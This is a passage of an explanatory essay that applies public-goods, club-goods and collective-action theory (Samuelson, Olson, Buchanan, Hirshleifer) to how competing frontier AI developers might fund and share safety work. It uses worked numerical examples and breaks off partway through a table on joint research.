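# Shared AI safety investment among competing firms: public goods, club goods and collective action

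## Public goods, club goods and the parts of AI safety

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, investors and staff. Much of what each hopes to earn is rent, meaning profit above the competitive level, which it collects only while its models can do things that other models can't. These companies also spend money on safety, which includes research into making models behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse and, occasionally, holding a model back. Some of that spending helps only the firm that pays for it. But competitors can copy a published method, and they also benefit when another firm prevents an accident that would have hurt them. "Shared safety" means safety work or restraint by one developer that benefits other developers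 as well.

A firm that makes its money from capabilities its competitors lack may have little reason to pay for safety its competitors also enjoy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treated responsible development as a possible collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter on the danger of a late-stage race that leaves no time for safety precautions, and proposes that developers coordinate their safety research. Whether they have reason to do so depends a good deal on what they would be paying for.

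### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable when someone can keep those who don't pay from using it. The two properties give four classes:

- A private good is rival and excludable. If one person eats a sandwich nobody else can, and the shop hands it over only for money.
- A club good is excludable but not rival, at least until it gets crowded. A new subscriber to a streaming service takes nothing from the others, and the company can lock out anyone who stops paying.
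- A common-pool resource is rival but hard to close to users. Every fish that one boat lands is a fish fewer for the other boats, and nobody can easily fence the sea.
- A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, including people who pay no local tax.

Accounts of the modern theory of public goods usually start with Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined them as goods for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Public Goods* traces the idea further back, to John Stuart Mill, Ugo Mazzola and Knut Wicksell.

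Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage water, forests and policing, thought it a mistake to treat the four classes as facts about the goods themselves. As *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) explains, they held that both properties come in degrees, and that whether anyone can exclude non-payers depends on the technology and institutions of the time. This matters more for AI than for street lamps, because an AI developer can to some extent choose which class a safety finding belongs to. The finding is fully excludable while it stays on the developer's own servers, and stops being excludable once it is published.

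Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a group should have. With a private good, each buyer compares the price with the benefit to that buyer alone. With a public good every user benefits from the same unit, so the benefits add up across users. The costs don't, because, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *Public Goods* points out, people share the use of the unit and not the making of it. Writing MB for the benefit that one more unit brings to a given user and MC for the cost of that unit, Samuelson's condition for *n* users is:

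MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

In words: keep adding to the good until the benefits of the last unit, summed over everyone who enjoys it, just cover its cost. A developer that decides alone sees only its own term on the left. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they gain $20 million, and not one of them has reason to buy it. (Olson's argument that groups underpay for what all members use starts from this gap.)

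The condition applies to everyone who benefits from safe models, including customers and bystanders as well as developers. A deal that satisfies it for five companies can still lead to much less safety investment than the condition would require if everyone else were included.

### The parts of AI safety, one by one

Alignment methods are techniques for getting a model to do what its developer intends. Once a method is published, anyone can use it without leaving less for others, so published methods are about as pure a public good as the industry produces. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles. Firms have extensively refined this and related methods, which remain central to frontier systems. According to the paper, safety research meets the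 usual case for a public grant because it has high upfront fixed costs and large spillovers, which are benefits of one firm's research that reach other firms without payment.

Two things complicate this. First, a free method is worth little to those who can't run it. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, make this point about openly licensed AI systems, which most people can't use because they lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise. This matters little among frontier developers, since all of them have the computers. The second problem does affect them, because much safety work also makes models more capable. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call this the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and several partner institutions. They count incident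 response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content as fairly separable from capability, but not alignment research, work on reliability or methods for supervising very capable models. When a developer publishes safety work that also improves capability, it gives away some of its rent.

Private threat and incident reports are club goods. Suppose one developer notices that a criminal group is using its model to write malware, or finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards, and warns the others. Any number of developers can use the same warning, but the sender can restrict it to recipients who have promised to send warnings of their own. Members can then cut off anyone who stops reporting. The main drawback for the sender is embarrassment, though there is also some risk that a competitor will use the news.

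In a joint model evaluation, developers test one another's models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, or agree on a common set of tests. The results are also a club good as long as participants keep them among themselves. If participants publish the tests, the tests become a public good, and access to them no longer gives other firms a reason to join.

Public trust in the industry is harder to place. Customers and legislators often judge "AI companies" as a lot, and a developer with no record of its own can live off that trust without asking anyone. So it isn't excludable. Is it rival? A careful developer's use of the trust takes nothing from the others. A careless release can spend, in an afternoon, trust that every developer was relying on, and in this respect a shared reputation behaves like a fishery. It probably belongs somewhere between a public good and a common-pool resource,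 nearer to the latter the more careless firms there are. (How strongly one firm's accident hurts the rest is an empirical matter, and nuclear power and chemicals have the longer record.)

Restraint on pace, or pacing, means slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for it in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. If slowing down lowers the chance of a disaster that would end every firm's profits, it lowers that chance equally for firms that slow down and firms that don't, which makes pacing a public good. It is a hard one to provide, because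 a firm that slows down gives up some of its lead.

Finally, the time of skilled evaluators is an ordinary private good. Someone who spends March testing one company's model can't spend it testing another's, and whoever pays the salary decides which model gets tested. Blomquist and colleagues say the same of computing power, research funding and specialised talent in general, which are all rival and excludable even where the knowledge they produce is open to everyone.

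"AI safety" therefore covers several goods, and an arrangement that works for one can be useless for another. A membership rule can get firms to contribute to incident reporting, but it doesn't help with pacing, because a developer that refuses to slow down still benefits from the lower risk. When a firm hires evaluators away from a competitor, the total number of evaluators stays the same.

### How contributions add up

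Rivalry and excludability leave something out. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, note that it also matters whether the outcome hinges on a single actor or on some combination of actors. Economists had mostly assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. With X for the amount available to all and x₁ to xₙ for the individual contributions:

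- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the smallest contribution sets the level
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so the largest single contribution sets the level

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city under attack to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can combine. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, only the stretch built with the least effort counts. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

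A small calculation in Varian's framework shows how much the rule matters. Suppose, for illustration, that five identical developers each value the absence of a disaster at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort, and that the chance of disaster is e⁻ˣ for a level of safety x. Under the sum rule, the developers stop once they have together reduced the chance of disaster to 10 percent, because another unit of effort would then be worth less than 1 to any one of them. Samuelson's condition counts the benefit to all five, so under it they would continue until the chance was 2 percent. Ten developers would still stop at 10 percent, while Samuelson's condition would call for 1 percent.

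Under the weakest-link rule, raising the safety level by one unit takes a unit of effort from every developer. Total effort and total benefit both grow with the number of developers, so the right level is 10 percent, which each developer would also choose if it could count on the others to match. This is why Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule considerably reduces underprovision. But 10 percent is only the best of many equilibria (states in which no one gains by changing course alone). Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a lone developer's effort produces no safety if the others do nothing.

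Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule. In Varian's simpler model, both rules lead to the same outcome. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the rest free ride, enjoying the shared good without contributing to it.

The rules differ more when developers are unequal. In Varian's model, the developer most willing to invest in safety sets its level under the sum rule, while the least willing sets it under the weakest-link rule. Newcomers with high safety costs therefore lower safety for everyone under the weakest-link rule. If developers move one after another under that rule, and each can observe the one before, only the best equilibrium remains. Under the sum rule, moving in turn leaves safety the same or lower, because an early mover can invest little and rely on the next firm. *An experimental evaluation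 of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports that players who moved in sequence behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while players who submitted sealed bids only partly reached the ideal outcome.

Here is a reasonable assignment for the parts of AI safety:

| Part of safety | Class of good | How contributions add up |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment methods | Public good | Best shot for a breakthrough, sum for routine refinement |
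| Private threat and incident reports | Club good | Sum: each developer sees attacks that others miss |
| Joint model evaluations | Club good, or public good after publication | Sum for building the tests, weakest link for coverage |
| Public trust in the industry | Between public good and common-pool resource | Weakest link |
| Restraint on pace | Public good | Weakest link |
| Time of skilled evaluators | Private good | Sum of hours, each of which only one project can use |

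Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the entry for restraint, because in it a developer that slows down does not always reduce the hazard. The hazard depends on the capability frontier, defined as the higher of the two firms' capabilities, and on how far that frontier is ahead of safety. The least restrained firm at the front therefore sets the risk for both, and a pause by the firm in second place changes nothing until it would have caught up.

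But one reassuring part of the weakest-link result, that a party will do its share if it is sure the others will, doesn't carry over to a pause. In Varian's game, a party that does less than the others only saves effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that breaks a pause also gains profit, because each firm's income rises with its own capability and falls with its competitor's. It may therefore want to defect even when it is sure that the other firm will keep to the pause. They find that when disaster risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium.

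### Two earlier classifications

A post by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, classified parts of AI safety using the five types of public good in Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*: single best effort, weakest link, aggregate effort, mutual restraint and coordination. The post assumes that governments, not companies, lead the development of superhuman AI. It classes the technical problems of controlling an AI and giving it the right values as a single-best-effort good, like defence against asteroids, because one large country has enough reason to pay for all of it. It classes keeping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint, like the non-use of nuclear weapons, which is much harder to secure.

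Blomquist and colleagues consider companies as well as states, and expect companies to underinvest in safety because they bear its costs but can't capture all of its benefits. They use only the sum, weakest-link and best-shot types. They class shared standards for safety assessment as sum (aggregate effort), basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction as weakest link, and advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or robustness as best shot.

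Both classify technical breakthroughs the same way but draw rather different conclusions. AI Impacts expects that somebody would make a serious attempt. The Oxford paper warns that calling safety a public good could discourage private investment if companies come to expect that they must give their advances away. These views are compatible. Asteroid defence gets built if it is worth the money to one country, and a leading developer may well find a safety breakthrough worth the money for its own models. But under Hirshleifer's result, the sole provider stops where its own benefit runs out (at 10 percent in the example above, when 2 percent would be better), and nothing in the best-shot rule makes it publish what it finds.

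The larger difference is over restraint, which has no heading in the Oxford paper's three-way list, although the paper does describe competitive pressure between states as a prisoner's dilemma. AI Impacts gives restraint its own type, for the sharing of benefits. It is also optimistic about the technical work, but conditionally: governments would probably make a substantial attempt *if* they were not racing one another. The same condition presumably holds for companies, so how much any of them invests in technical work, the best-shot good, depends on whether the front-runners have supplied restraint, the weakest-link good.

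## Olson's argument that groups underpay for what all members use

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group may fail to act on a goal all its members share, even if every member is rational. His first case was a competitive industry. Wheat farmers, for example, would all gain from a higher price, and the price would rise if they grew less. But a farmer who cuts back alone sells a smaller crop at practically the same low price, so each prefers that the others cut back. Nor will a farmer pay dues to a lobby for price supports, since all wheat farmers would get the supports whether or not they paid.

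Olson defines a collective good as one that no member of the group can be kept from using, whether or not they have paid for it. Defence and courts are examples, and Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to appeal to.

### What one member will buy

Write V for the value of the good to the whole group, Vᵢ for its value to member *i*, C for its total cost and T for the amount supplied. Member *i*'s fraction of the benefit is Fᵢ = Vᵢ/V. A member acting alone keeps buying until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains:

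Fᵢ × dV/dT = dC/dT

Here dV/dT is what the group gains from one more unit and dC/dT is what that unit costs. The group does best where dV/dT = dC/dT, which is Samuelson's condition again. But a member that gets a fifth of the benefit stops when one more unit would still bring the group five times what the unit costs.

That determines how much a member buys if it buys any. It may buy none, because the first units of a collective good tend to be expensive. Somebody has to set up an organisation, or build a whole facility before any of it works. A member goes ahead alone only if its own benefit exceeds the total cost, Vᵢ > C, or equivalently Fᵢ > C/V.

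The members' fractions of the group's gain add up to one, but their separate purchases total less than the best amount for the group. As in Varian's model of the sum rule, the member with the most to gain buys what it wants and the rest free ride.

### Five firms and a stock of safety

Suppose five developers can all use a stock of safety work, G, made up of tests, methods and reports. Each values the stock at *b* ln G, where *b* measures how much the firm has at stake: 4 for the largest, 2 for each of two others and 1 for each of the last two. Every unit costs 1. The numbers are invented, and because contributions add up, the example fits routine refinement of methods better than a pause. An extra unit is worth *b*/G to a firm, so its value falls as the stock grows.

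The largest firm buys until 4/G = 1, so it supplies 4 units. Another unit would then be worth 0.5 to a firm with *b* = 2 and 0.25 to a firm with *b* = 1, but it would cost either of them 1, so they supply nothing. The best level for the five firms together is 10 units, where (4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/G = 1.

If each unit shared also costs its giver 0.6 in lost rent, the largest firm stops where 4/G = 1.6, and supply falls to 2.5. If the other four firms gain that 0.6, the five lose nothing as a group, and the right level is still 10. If competition passes it to customers through lower prices, the five lose it as a group, and the best level for them falls to 6.25.

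Customers and bystanders also benefit from safety. If they value it at 20 ln G, the best level for everyone, including the firms, is 30, but five firms that fully solved their own collective action problem would still choose only 10.

### Why the largest member pays

In the example, the firm with the most at stake ends up worse off than the two firms with *b* = 2. It pays for all 4 units of safety and has a net value of 1.55, while each of the other two gets the same safety for free and has a net value of 2.77. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones, since the small members are only acting in their own interest.

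Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for this pattern in NATO, where one member's spending on deterrence protects the others. They ranked 14 members by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence in 1964. The United States ranked first on both, spending 9 percent on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation was 0.49, which is statistically significant but leaves many exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy and spent the second-highest share, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

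Their comparison with NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots is more telling. For these the members had agreed in advance what percentage of each project every country would pay, and the pattern reversed: smaller economies gave a *larger* share of their income than bigger ones did. So the same countries behaved differently under a different payment rule, which is hard to put down to national character. (It isn't a clean test, though, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and the host countries would eventually own them.)

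Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing small members about fairness was pointless, and that alliances should split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to who benefits from it. In the five-firm example, the largest firm would pay 0.4 of each unit, the middling firms 0.2 each and the small ones 0.1 each. Every firm then wants exactly 10 units, since 4/10 = 0.4, 2/10 = 0.2 and 1/10 = 0.1. But it matters a lot which units they split:

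| Firm | Net value if the largest pays for 4 units alone | Net value if all five split the cost of 10 units | Net value if the largest pays for 4 and all five split the other 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 4 | 1.55 | 5.21 | 2.81 |
| *b* = 2 (each) | 2.77 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| *b* = 1 (each) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Four of the five firms would presumably refuse to split the whole bill, even though doing so looks fair, because it leaves them slightly worse off than free riding did. If the largest firm keeps paying for what it would have bought anyway, and the five split only the cost of the addition, everyone gains. The drawback is that the largest firm still pays most of the total.

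The largest firm would probably struggle to bargain for better terms by threatening to stop contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the smaller side usually has the advantage, because the large member would suffer most if it carried out its threat and could win only a small contribution by making it.

The zeros in the example are more extreme than one should expect in practice, because the example leaves out income effects. A member that gets safety for free has more money left over and may spend some of it on more safety. This makes the split less lopsided but doesn't even it out. In an extreme emergency, the split may not be lopsided at all. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces arrived in large numbers, as though more security was worth buying however much its ally supplied. Even then, according to Olson and Zeckhauser, allies acting separately buy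 too little.

Members also contribute more when their spending benefits them privately. A country that keeps an army partly for its own quarrels adds to the alliance's strength, so Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust one another may be better defended. Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, surveyed the following quarter-century of work and presented, alongside the original model, a "joint product" model in which the same spending yields both private and shared benefits. Much AI safety work looks like a joint product, because a model that does what its user intends is also easier to sell. If each unit brought its buyer a private gain *p* and a loss of rent *r*, the largest firm would supply 4/(1 + *r* − *p*) units. That is 10 units if *p* is 0.6 and *r* is zero, and 2.5 if those values are swapped. (In the first case, the right level would also rise, to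 25, if the private gain were new value rather than business taken from the other four firms.) The amount of shared safety that developers supply on their own could therefore depend less on their number than on whether safety work wins them customers faster than it helps their competitors.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether any member would act alone and whether members notice what the others do.

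A privileged group has at least one member that gains enough to pay the entire cost itself. Suppose the five developers want a single testing programme that costs 3 and is worth 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 to them. The largest firm would still gain 1 after paying the full cost, so the programme will probably get built.

Now suppose the programme costs 6. The five together would gain 10, but no firm will pay 6 for something worth 4 at most. This is an intermediate group, because at least two firms have to act together and each is big enough for the others to notice if it drops out. Olson thought theory could not determine the outcome. A firm might keep paying because it fears the arrangement would collapse without it, or it might stop and gamble that the others will carry on.

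In a latent group, no member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. If the same total benefit of 10 were spread over a thousand firms, each would gain 0.01. No firm would notice if another didn't pay its dues, so none would retaliate. Olson claimed categorically that such groups won't supply themselves with a collective good unless something else makes their members contribute.

Olson argued that a large group can get its members to contribute by using selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. His examples include the American Medical Association, which he thought doctors joined for its journals and its help against malpractice suits. They would have benefited from its lobbying even if they hadn't joined.

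His account of the Farm Bureau, an American farmers' organisation, comes closer to a test of his theory. Members at first had priority with the county agent, a publicly funded adviser on farming methods. The Bureau had 466,000 members in 1921. Then an agreement limited how far the agents could work for the Bureau or favour its members, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000. It fell even though the Bureau was winning more legislation that farmers wanted over the same years. Olson's theory predicts this decline, although falling farm incomes may also have contributed.

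The five developers would also need an incentive of this sort. Under the arrangement in which they split the cost of the last 6 units, a firm with *b* = 1 pays 0.6. If it leaves and the other four continue, their best level is 9 units. The firm that left saves 0.6 and loses only about 0.1 in safety, so it is better off by roughly 0.5. To keep it in, the others must be able to withhold something worth more than 0.5 to it, such as access to their incident reports.

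### Groups that want members and groups that don't

Olson noticed that a lobby almost always welcomes another member, whereas a firm in a market wants fewer competitors. He attributed the difference to the kind of benefit each seeks. Any number of firms can enjoy a tax cut, so firms that want one form an inclusive group, in which newcomers help pay for the lobbying. But customers will buy only a limited amount at a higher price, so each firm's sales reduce what the others can sell. Firms seeking a higher price therefore form an exclusive group.

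An inclusive group can tolerate some free riders because they take nothing from the members who contribute, but an exclusive group usually can't tolerate even one. If four firms hold back output to raise the price and the fifth doesn't, the fifth can expand until it has taken the whole gain, unless its costs rise steeply as it grows. Since everyone must agree, any firm can hold out for most of the proceeds. Olson therefore expected much more hard bargaining and more failures in exclusive groups.

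Olson would say that whether AI developers form an inclusive or an exclusive group depends on what they are trying to get. They are an inclusive group when they share incident reports and published tests, because one more firm reporting attacks makes the pool more useful, and one that reads without reporting does little harm. When they compete for customers and rent, they are an exclusive group, like any other firms in a concentrated market. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* draws a related distinction between coordination problems such as building common platforms, where interests mostly align, and races, where they don't.

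Slowing AI development has features of both inclusive and exclusive goods, in Olson's terms. The lower risk of disaster is an inclusive benefit, but firms produce it by holding back, as in a cartel, and a firm that stops holding back gains at the others' expense. An agreement to slow down therefore needs nearly every leading firm to join, and each of them knows that the others need its participation.

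The comparison with NATO is weakest here. Olson and Zeckhauser stressed that an ally only loses when another ally falls, while a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt. An AI developer may both lose public trust and gain customers when a competitor has a serious accident, so it could reasonably be unsure whether to help prevent the next one.

Labour unions are similarly ambivalent. Olson noted that they preach working-class solidarity but also set apprenticeship rules that keep workers out of particular trades. Developers might likewise want newcomers to join the safety agreement but stay out of the market. A safety standard could achieve both if it were expensive enough to meet.

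### Is a handful small enough?

Olson held that small groups serve their common interests better than large ones. Only a few companies train frontier models, so on a hopeful reading, they should be able to fund the safety work they all use.

Olson's evidence shows that small groups of firms can organise. He attributed the political strength of American business to the small number of firms in most industries. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 percent of the cost. He also cited the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while the others averaged 14.

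But these associations mostly sought tariffs, tax breaks and favorable regulation. These are inclusive goods for the industry that others pay for, and no member gives up a lead over its competitors to get them. The record suggests that AI developers would find it easy to set up a joint lobby. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would share safety work that reduces their rents.

A group can also count as privileged fairly easily. The five firms in the example do, because any one of them would buy some safety if it were the only buyer, yet together they buy 4 units when 10 would be best. For anything too expensive for one firm, a handful of developers is an intermediate group, which Olson predicts may or may not succeed.

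Being in a small group also helps only if members can see what the others contribute. Olson defined a noticeable contribution by what members actually know, given the arrangements they have. Firms can count a competitor's published papers, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has had none or has kept quiet about them. Five firms could therefore behave like a latent group when it comes to reporting incidents, each assuming that nobody will notice its silence. An outside auditor could change that even if the number of firms stayed the same.

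### Objections to Olson

Critics have objected that group size doesn't really drive the result. Adding a hundred firms with *b* = 1 to the example doesn't reduce supply, because the largest firm still buys 4 units. Olson conceded the logical point in a footnote but called such cases empirically trivial, because goods wanted by large groups nearly always cost more than any one member would gain from them. His fallback was that the shortfall still grows, as it does in the example when the right level rises from 10 to 110. That reply is fair but limited, and the objection has some force for published safety methods, which aren't rival.

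Supply in the example does depend on how concentrated the stakes are. If the largest firm splits into four firms with *b* = 1 each, the industry's total stake is still 10, but supply drops from 4 to 2. Vigorous competition can therefore conflict with plentiful voluntary safety work. The number of firms still matters because more firms take longer to find, persuade and organise. Olson counted these organising costs separately.

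Another objection is that people have motives besides self-interest. Olson argued that status and friendship are themselves selective incentives, since a group can snub a member who doesn't contribute and honour one who does. He treated conscience the same way, provided that only the person who shirks feels guilty. He still declined to explain any of his cases by moral motives, partly because nobody can prove what moved a person, so a theory relying on them might be untestable. This concern seems right, but it also applies to his own theory, because if every motive for contributing counts as a selective incentive, it is difficult to say what behaviour would refute the theory.

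Olson argued that unselfishness wouldn't solve the problem in a large group. Even a farmer who cares more about other farmers than about himself won't cut his crop to raise the price, because the effect on anyone would be too small to notice. Olson compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail. That is persuasive for thousands of farmers, but a leading AI developer is in a different position because its contribution may be the largest part of what exists. If the largest firm in the example gave the benefit to outsiders a tenth of the weight it gives its own, it would supply 6 units instead of 4. However, it would be paying for all 6 while its competitors paid for none, and its shareholders might eventually object.

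## Clubs and joint research among rivals

The largest firm in the five-firm example paid for safety that its competitors used for free. It could avoid this if it could exclude firms that didn't pay. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, the economist James Buchanan (1965) worked out how a group that can exclude people should run itself, in particular how many members it should have.

Buchanan noticed that poorer communities organise shared swimming pools while richer families have their own, so the number of people who share the same good can differ. He therefore treated the number of sharers as something people choose for every good, even a pair of shoes, which two people can share if each accepts sometimes going without. The best number is one for a purely private good and unlimited for a purely public one. Most goods fall in between, and one can classify them only after working out how many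 people would want to share them.

### How many to admit

A club decides how much of the good to provide and how many members to admit. Samuelson's condition, applied within the club, determines the amount. Members admit people until the saving from splitting the cost with one more member equals the loss from that member's presence. The club makes the two choices together because a bigger facility is worth sharing more widely and a bigger membership can justify a bigger facility.

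If *n* members split a cost C equally, and each loses *d* for every other member, then

cost per member = C/n + d(n − 1)

In a swimming pool, *d* comes from crowding. Safety tests don't get crowded, but for companies that share them, *d* is leaked secrets and lost rent, since sharing may reveal what a developer is working on or help a competitor build a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises this problem for states, which may fear that joint safety research will advance a rival's capabilities more than their own.

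Suppose a testing facility costs 12 and is worth 5 to each of twelve developers. Each developer that joins also loses 0.3 for every other member.

| Members | Share of the facility | Loss from other members | Total cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 12.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 3.60 |
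| 12 | 1.00 | 3.30 | 4.30 |

The sixth member saves each of the first five 0.40 and costs each of them 0.30. A seventh would save each existing member only 0.29, less than the 0.30 it would cost them, so the club stops at six members. The six developers left outside would still gain from joining a club of twelve, because each would bear costs of 4.30 for a benefit worth 5, but the existing members have no reason to admit them. The outsiders can form a second club on the same terms.

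Two clubs are better than one for the firms, but not necessarily for anyone else. If the 0.3 goes to customers through lower prices, it is a loss only to the industry. One facility for twelve developers would then do the same job as two at a cost of 12 instead of 24, and the extra 12 would only protect the firms' rents.

The best size is close to the square root of C/*d*. All twelve developers would belong in one club if the facility cost 48 and was worth enough to them, or if *d* fell to a quarter of its value. Some safety work may have a very low *d*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis by researchers from several countries, notes that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Club theory suggests sharing such work with every developer, especially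 when it is expensive, and doing cheap but revealing work in small groups.

### Why clubs exclude

A club excludes people partly to limit *d* and partly to get its members to pay. In *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea, Marciano (2021) quotes Buchanan describing club theory as "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". Buchanan thought people would be reluctant to share costs if they expected to get the benefits anyway. He agreed with Olson that small groups cooperate more readily because their members react to one another, but he thought even small groups need a way to keep free riders out. He believed that sufficiently flexible property law could make almost anything excludable, including lighthouses and vaccines.

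Research is a difficult case because knowledge leaks. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) models firms that decide whether to join a research venture and how much information to share with other members. Members can block an applicant that would lower their profits. The more they share, the more information leaks to outside firms. When sharing costs nothing, members share everything or nothing, depending on how much leaks to outsiders. Ventures that include more of the industry are more likely to share, presumably because fewer outsiders benefit. Buchanan's formula does not account for these leaks, which are a reason to admit more than six firms.

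Few real ventures go that far. Atallah cites a small sample of 27 cooperative research agreements from the 1980s, none of which included a whole industry, and another study that found industry-wide ventures mostly dealt with regulation. This fits Olson's trade associations, which also organised around goods that didn't make any member lose its lead. Atallah also mentions reports that technology leaders in Japan were more reluctant to join some consortia, and that some firms kept their best researchers out of joint projects.

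The example shows why a leader might hesitate. Suppose one developer has better technology than the rest and loses 0.75 for every other member. In a club of six it loses 3.75, so with an equal share of the facility's cost it would bear 5.75 for something worth 5. But as Marciano explains, Buchanan wanted each member's share to reflect what that member was willing to pay. If the other five paid for the whole facility, the leader would bear only 3.75 and join, and the others would bear 3.90 each. The leader, which has the most to lose, would then pay nothing towards the facility, whereas in Olson's account the member with the most to gain pays the most. With an ordinary sixth member, however, the other five would bear only 3.50 each, so they would want the leader only if it brought each of them something worth at least another 0.40, such as better tests.

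### When the outsiders set the level

Clubs work poorly when safety is a weakest-link good. If an accident at any of the twelve developers would hurt them all, the shared risk depends on the least-tested model, and a club of six leaves the other six without the tests. Members may still gain from making their own products safer, but they do not reduce the shared risk.

Opening the club to all twelve would cost each of the original members 0.80 more. That may be a good bargain, but a club that judges each application separately will stop at six. The seventh through eleventh members would each raise everyone's cost slightly without improving the weakest link, because at least one developer would still be outside. If the club instead plans for full membership, the last developer may demand a high price for joining.

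A second club solves this only if its tests are as good as the first club's, since otherwise its weaker tests set the level for both. It also needs enough members. With eight developers instead of twelve, the two left outside a club of six would have to pay 6.30 each for a facility worth 5, so they would not build one. Admitting both to the first club would cost its six members 0.10 each.

Two clubs could also open their facilities to each other. *Sharing among Clubs* (1992) models this for clubs whose use varies unpredictably and finds that each then relies on the other's provision. Charging visitors reduces this reliance but leads to too little sharing.

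The larger difficulty is that withholding safety tests from a developer that won't pay makes its models less safe, which also hurts the club's members if safety is a weakest-link good. A careless developer can guess that the members won't withhold the tests for long. The members would do better to give it the tests and withhold something else it wants, such as a seal of approval that large customers ask for. Sharing incident reports only among members causes less trouble, because each report adds to what they know even if some developers don't belong. But an accident that a withheld warning could have prevented might damage trust in the whole industry.

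### Two competitors that do research together

Buchanan's theory takes the loss from another member as given. Where members compete in a market, that loss depends on how much each learns from the others and on what it does with the knowledge. The standard model of this comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Its assumptions are:

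- Two firms sell the same product. If they sell Q units in total, the price is *a* − *b*Q.
- Research lowers the cost of making each unit. Firm *i*'s unit cost is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is its own research and xⱼ is its competitor's. The spillover, β, is the fraction of a competitor's research that reaches the firm, and lies between 0 and 1.
- Research costs γx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.
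- The firms choose their research first. Then, knowing both amounts, they choose their outputs, each maximising its own profit.

Working backwards from the last step, firm *i* will produce

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The term 2β − 1 gives the effect of a competitor's research on firm *i*. That research lowers the competitor's costs, which takes sales from firm *i*, but part of it also lowers firm *i*'s costs. Overall, firm *i* loses if β is below one half and gains if it is above.

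A firm that chooses research alone ignores what it does to its competitor, and each firm then does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in output, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second amount is larger only when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which means β is greater than one half. Each firm's research then helps the other, so the firms agree to do more of it. At lower values of β, research harms the other firm, and they agree to do less.

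The table uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. In the last two rows, firms pool all their results, so β is 1.

| Spillover | How the firms choose research | Research per firm | Fall in unit cost | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Apart | 2.63 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 12.31 |
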